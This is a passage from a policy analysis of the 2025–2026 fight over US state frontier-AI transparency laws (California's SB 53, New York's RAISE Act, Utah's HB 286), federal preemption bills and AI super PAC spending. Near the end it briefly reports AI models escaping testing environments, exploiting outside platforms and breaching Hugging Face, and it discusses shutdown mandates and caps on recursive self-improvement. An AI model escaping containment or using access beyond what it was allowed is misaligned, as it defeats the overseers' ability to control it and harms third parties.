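Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that business interests seemed to have won out over safety, and that Anthropic's draft bill arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthropic defended the proposals as "sensible policies", but it agreed to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim and Sacks both saw self-interest in the draft, but Sacks thought it would burden Anthropic's smaller rivals, while Hashim thought it would shield Anthropic from stronger regulation.

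### Delay and competition with China

In the August exchange, Sacks warned that a federal AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. He wrote that models would wait in "long queues" for testing and approval, and that this would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints". If a few months' lead matters as much as Sacks believes, a slow approval process could be harmful even if it rejected nothing.

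But under SB 53, a developer may publish its transparency report when it releases a model, without waiting for an official to read or approve it. New York's original RAISE Act was more open to this objection because it banned unreasonably risky releases, but the legislature removed the ban. Disclosure might still slow a company slightly, since staff who write safety reports could be doing other work, but that effect is much smaller than the one Sacks described.

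Kahn also replied that China has its own AI rules, and that its rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than the American ones. This weakens the claim that only the United States would bear such burdens, though labelling rules do not delay the training of a frontier model.

### Ideology in the models

Sacks objected that Colorado's AI law would affect the content of models' answers. The law, passed in 2024, requires developers and users of high-risk AI systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Sacks said the only way he could see for developers to comply was to add a "DEI layer" (for diversity, equity and inclusion) that stopped models from giving answers with a disparate impact on protected groups. He called the result "woke AI".

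Even for Colorado, this is a prediction about how companies would respond, since the law does not dictate what a model says. But the worry is reasonable, because a developer that is responsible for discriminatory results has a motive to adjust its model's answers. SB 53 gives developers no such motive, because it covers only catastrophic risks.

### Punishing harmful uses instead

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that general laws against harmful uses, such as fraud and discrimination, go out of date more slowly than technical ones. They point to a 1998 child safety law that lists fax as a valid way to give consent. They also doubt that paperwork makes anyone safer. A malicious developer could follow every required procedure and still release a harmful product. An honest small company might also neglect everyday safety problems because it is busy writing about catastrophic ones.

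Sacks would rely on product liability, which lets injured people sue the maker of a defective product. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down, but should not ask for an exemption from antitrust law or for an approval process that replaced liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). By then he had left his White House post and was chairing the president's council of science advisers. He also suggested that fears of AI were overblown and "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

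Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without officials having to decide in advance what careful means. It works less well for the harms SB 53 covers. An attack that killed thousands of people could cost far more than the developer could pay, which would leave the developer with too little financial reason to prevent it. Criminal law has a similar limit, because someone willing to release a biological weapon may not care about the punishment.

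Disclosure doesn't have to replace liability, and it can help a court establish what a company knew. Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz also differ on how far liability should go. The firm fought SB 1047 partly because it would have made developers liable for other people's misuse of their models. If developers didn't have to disclose anything or compensate victims of misuse, the law could do little except punish the user afterwards.

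Perault and Ramaswamy are right that the safety benefit of disclosure is unproven. California will not publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, an article critical of Sacks, alleges that Google and OpenAI are already violating SB 53 by failing to follow their own plans. If so, publishing the plans has exposed the lapses without preventing them.

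### The constitutional arguments

Perault and Ramaswamy's main legal argument relies on the *Pike* test, which weighs a law's burdens against its benefits. They have to explain why AI developers should win when the pork producers lost in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. They note that a pork farm could convert its whole operation to California's standard, set aside part of it for California, or stop selling there. It could also pass some of the cost on to customers. An AI developer may have none of these options. It can't keep a freely downloadable model out of one state or confine a safety framework to one state's risks, and a free chatbot has no price to raise. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* also rejects the comparison with pork.

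This argument works better for downloadable models than for services that a company runs itself. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether a service can tell which state a user is in. A company that runs its own chatbot can usually tell, at least roughly, and could withdraw from a state. But being unable to withdraw matters much less if complying with the law is a small burden. Perault and Ramaswamy put the cost of the pork law at $290 million to $348 million, and the law survived. They have no figure for SB 53, and that helps California because a challenger has to prove the burden.

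Such challenges are still possible after *Ross*. Perault and Ramaswamy write that a majority of the Supreme Court found the burden on pork producers insufficient, but NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023) notes that no majority opinion resolved the *Pike* question. Perault and Ramaswamy count six justices who wanted to keep the *Pike* test, four of whom sided with the producers. Opponents with good evidence of high costs might therefore do better than the producers did.

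Opponents also argue that a state may not regulate conduct outside its borders. All nine justices in *Ross* rejected an "almost per se" rule against state laws that have the practical effect of doing so, but some lower courts still apply a narrower version. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law that regulated the prices drug manufacturers charged wholesalers for insulin that eventually reached Minnesota consumers, even when the sale took place outside the state. SB 53 sets no prices, but its definition of a frontier developer has no geographic limit. A developer with no business in California would be the best plaintiff to challenge it, if one exists. Andreessen Horowitz's own primer, *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, grants that the doctrine leaves states "significant room" to regulate.

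The First Amendment may be a greater danger to SB 53. Perault and Ramaswamy cite recent rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California, that social media disclosure laws burdened free speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court objected to a requirement that platforms report how they defined categories such as hate speech. Courts usually give states more freedom to require disclosure of plain facts, and much of what SB 53 requires is factual, such as release dates and incidents. But companies must also explain in their frameworks how they decide which capabilities are dangerous, and a judge could treat that as a compelled opinion on a disputed subject.

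### Utah's HB 286

In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, proposed a transparency law for frontier AI in Utah. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), known as HB 286, copied much of SB 53, including its compute and revenue thresholds and its reporting deadlines. Its maximum penalties matched New York's, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill also let the state accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of its own.

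HB 286 went further than SB 53 in some respects. Theft or accidental release of model weights counted as an incident even if nobody was hurt, and the whistleblower section defined employees more broadly. The main addition was a child protection plan, which large frontier developers would have had to publish for any chatbot with at least a million monthly users that minors were likely to use. As with the catastrophic risk plan, the company would have chosen the safeguards and then had to follow them.

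A Utah House committee approved HB 286 on 27 January with no votes against. On 12 February the White House sent the state Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), in which the administration declared itself "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". White House officials had already urged Fiefia in several conversations to drop the bill, according to Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill*. A source told Axios that the officials offered no changes that would make it acceptable.

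The administration gave few reasons. The memo identified no objectionable provisions and made no legal argument. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when asked, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, replied that Sacks had himself pushed to loosen controls on selling Nvidia chips to China, which Toscano considered a much greater security risk. In March, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued against state rules in general, saying that innovators needed certainty and only Congress could provide it.

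The memo is hard to reconcile with Sacks's promise about children. "Kid safety, we're going to protect," he had said of the campaign against state laws. "We're not pushing back on that." A White House official told NPR that the administration had never told a state it could not enact child safety protections, but did not comment on the memo. If the administration objected only to the frontier provisions, it could have asked Fiefia to remove them and keep the child protection plan, but it called the bill unfixable.

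Sacks had also praised Hochul for bringing New York's RAISE Act closer to SB 53, as Model Republic pointed out, and Fiefia had based HB 286 on SB 53. Sacks could consistently hold both positions if he would prefer no new state laws and regards matching ones as second best. That would explain why basing HB 286 on an existing law didn't make it acceptable. If so, the administration objects to more than the differences between state laws.

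Fiefia responded mildly that he hoped for common ground and a continuing dialogue. Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, said more bluntly that regulation "should be left to the states". But he made a distinction much like Andreessen Horowitz's, between building a model to compete with China and "selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". His remarks defended the bill's child protection plan more strongly than its rules on catastrophic risk.

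The full House never voted on HB 286 and filed it on 6 March with the bills that had not passed, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Fiefia blamed the White House. The bill had stalled at the beginning of February, before the memo but around the time officials began pressing him to drop it.

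## Courts, Congress and elections in 2026

The administration could press Utah's Republican legislators to drop a bill, but it had no such influence over California, New York or Illinois. Opponents needed a court ruling or an act of Congress to override those states' laws. By December 2026 they had neither, and Democrats had won control of Congress.

### The task force and the Colorado case

The attorney general set up the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January, just within the executive order's 30-day deadline. The founding memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), directs it to consult four White House officials about which laws to challenge. One of them was Sacks, as special adviser for AI and crypto.

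The first target was Colorado's SB24-205, a 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination that was due to take effect on 30 June. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it on 9 April, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April. The department had never before intervened in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. It did not immediately tell Axios whether the intervention was part of the work the executive order called for.

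The department argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) objected that the law required companies to prevent their products from having an unintentional disparate impact on people of a particular race or sex, and that it exempted discrimination meant to advance diversity or redress past discrimination. Neither objection would apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which have no rules on discrimination. The announcement did not mention interstate commerce or federal preemption, the legal grounds named in the executive order. Even a complete victory for the department would therefore have done little to settle whether states can enforce frontier transparency laws.

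No court ruled on the claim before Colorado changed the law, so opponents got no precedent to use elsewhere. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notice requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the move to a weaker law, but their effect is hard to judge because the legislature had amended the law before.

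At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast said it was still unclear whether the task force would win a ruling before Congress passed a statute. Its review of the year's federal actions mentions no lawsuit against a frontier transparency law. One reason may be that SB 53 was the only one of the three laws that companies already had to obey. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, and the main duties under Illinois's law start later still.

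### What the agencies did

The executive order gave the Commerce Department until 11 March to publish its list of "onerous" state laws. Broadband Breakfast's review mentions no published list, and so no sign that the department named SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Under the order, a state could lose broadband money only if one of its laws was on the list, and the FCC's deadline for starting work on a federal disclosure standard ran from the list's publication. The review reports no state losing money and no FCC proceeding.

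On 1 July, almost four months late, the FTC's commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement about AI accuracy. In the draft, the FTC argued that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal in late November, and Colorado had replaced its 2024 act before the FTC voted.

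The order did not deter state legislatures in general. Six months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI, they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### The price of preemption in Congress

On 20 March the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The framework was a set of recommendations, and any bill based on it would need Democratic votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Andy Jung, a supporter of preemption at the technology policy group TechFreedom, argued that preemption would take a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved (Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

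Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered such a compromise on 4 June. Two more House members from each party joined them in releasing a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The two lead sponsors said in a joint article that policy on a technology this transformative would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

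The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but let states regulate how people use and deploy them. Andreessen Horowitz had long wanted a similar division between federal and state regulation. In return, the draft would have put much of SB 53 into federal law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also covered whistleblowers and, unlike SB 53, independent verification organisations (private bodies that would check developers' safety work). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these provisions with the state laws.

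Reports differed on what would happen to the state frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* stated that the draft would not override them. But according to a document from Trahan's office, the California, New York and Illinois laws would be "federalized", and Roll Call noted that the bill did not distinguish that from preemption. State attorneys general would have kept a role in enforcing the federal standards, but state legislatures could not have set stricter ones during the three years.

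This was the safety groups' main complaint. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill turned the current floor into "a federal ceiling". His group had already begun advertising in Trahan's home state that week. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the focus on catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Public Citizen objected in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* that the federal government had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections of its own.

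On 23 July the sponsors introduced a revised version of the bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would have preempted less than the June draft but regulated the largest developers much more strictly than California does. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives the details.

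| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Heavier duties start at | $500 million revenue | $50 million revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending |
| Top tier | None | $5 billion revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending |
| Outside checks | None required | Yearly audit; continuous outside assessment for the top tier |
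| Power to halt a model | None | Yes, if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |

Under the emergency power, the secretary of commerce could have suspended the development, release or internal use of a model. A provisional order would have lasted up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. A final order would have required a written finding that the risk was imminent, and each renewal would have required a new finding. The developer could have demanded a quick hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order.

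Section 9 of the bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The sponsor's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the kind of law the clause targeted, but the word "new", read literally, might have spared laws already in force. Courts give more weight to a law's text than to a sponsor's summary, so the wording could have led to a lawsuit. Section 9 would not have affected general laws, rules for businesses that deploy AI, protections for minors or the states' own purchasing.

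Senators were discussing a similar trade. In September their negotiators wanted a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, and their draft would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of this became law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

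Both the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft combined the preemption that opponents wanted with a federal power to stop a model, which no state frontier transparency law contains. A company that mainly wanted a single regulator might have accepted that exchange, but one that disliked SB 53 because of its paperwork would have had little reason to.

### Leading the Future and the Bores primary

Some opponents were also trying to change who sat in Congress. Leading the Future, the super PAC that campaigns for a single national rulebook, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Other large donors included OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investor Ron Conway.

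The super PAC followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Fairshake built up a very large fund and used it to oppose candidates who favoured regulating the industry and to support friendly ones in both parties. The threat of such spending can influence politicians even in races where the group buys no advertisements.

A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later to support stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the money not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Public First is often correctly called Anthropic-backed. The company's restricted gifts could not pay for campaign advertisements, but they could free other donors' money for that purpose.

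The two networks fought their most expensive contest over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in the June Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. Published spending figures vary. Stan reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, a total of roughly $23 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, put the spending against Bores at $8.2 million. Sledge analysed Federal Election Commission records and found that the two networks spent a combined $21.3 million.

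The figures for spending against Bores agree closely, but subtracting them from the total in the federal records leaves about $13 million spent in his favour, not $15 million. Rounding, or a different choice of which allied committees to count, could explain the gap. On either figure, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than half. The race accounted for about two-fifths of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on primaries nationwide.

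Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, which kept an author of the RAISE Act out of Congress, as Leading the Future had wanted. The super PAC had spent $8 million on the race, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores lost despite having more outside money on his side, so his loss is poor evidence that the attacks decided the race.

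### The general election

After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it on safe seats its candidates were likely to win anyway.

The exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

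By then the network was having trouble raising money, and it reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and Conway regretted donating at all, according to a senior aide. Hashim and Irwin also noted that the network had spent $200,000 to support Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million. It had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October, so the $100 million announced at its launch probably included pledges that donors never paid.

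Before the vote, Hashim and Irwin thought that Leading the Future had misjudged public opinion. They believed voters overwhelmingly wanted regulation, which had made some of the group's positions "untenable", such as preemption without an equivalent federal standard. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. On election day, voters also sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

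The congressional results are weaker evidence about AI policy than these accounts suggest. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either Leading the Future or Public First lost, according to a Fortune count that Stan cited. If voters had been choosing between more and less AI regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. A national swing towards Democrats is a simpler explanation. A vote against a local data centre also doesn't show whether the voter wants developers to publish safety frameworks. AI probably decided few seats, but the campaign's money failed to produce a Congress more willing to preempt state law. Even OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was not working.

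### Where this left the opponents

On 19 November, about two weeks after the election, Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that called for "floor preemption". The federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast asked who would decide which laws are more protective. A state law with a shorter reporting deadline but a smaller fine, for example, is not clearly stronger or weaker than the federal act. The larger problem for opponents is that a floor would not give them a single rulebook.

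California had proposed much stricter rules the day before. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations that would have the state set minimum safety standards instead of letting each company write its own. Developers would need a verified way to shut down their models and independent testing throughout training and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

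These proposals revive the outside audits and shutdown requirement of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. His office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. He told reporters that he also wanted the plan to be a federal template (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). The legislature would still have to pass it. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, 2026, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*).

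If California enacts the plan, the complaint about a patchwork will become more convincing, because California would require safety measures that New York and Illinois do not. A framework written for one state would no longer come close to satisfying the others.

California was also testing the claim that existing law is enough. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The suit alleges that OpenAI failed to secure its testing environments and misled consumers about safety. It relies mainly on two older legal tools, the state's unfair competition law and the doctrine of public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major lab had identified. Tess Vartanian, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that both claims relied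 on "novel, untested legal arguments". A win for the state would support Sacks's view that courts can deal with such harms, although they would be doing so only after the harm had occurred.

Sacks had left his White House post by September, though he still chaired the president's council of science advisers. The opponents' best remaining protection in Washington is Trump's veto, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in each house. Trump could reject a bill that sets only minimum federal standards and insist on one that bars states from adding stricter rules.

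But a veto would leave the state laws in place. When the campaign began, developers faced no frontier transparency law if Congress deadlocked. Now they would still have to follow SB 53, New York's law is about to take effect, and California is preparing something stricter. Opponents therefore have more reason to bargain than they did in 2025, but they have less leverage. Hashim and Irwin expected Leading the Future to regroup with a more partisan plan for 2028.
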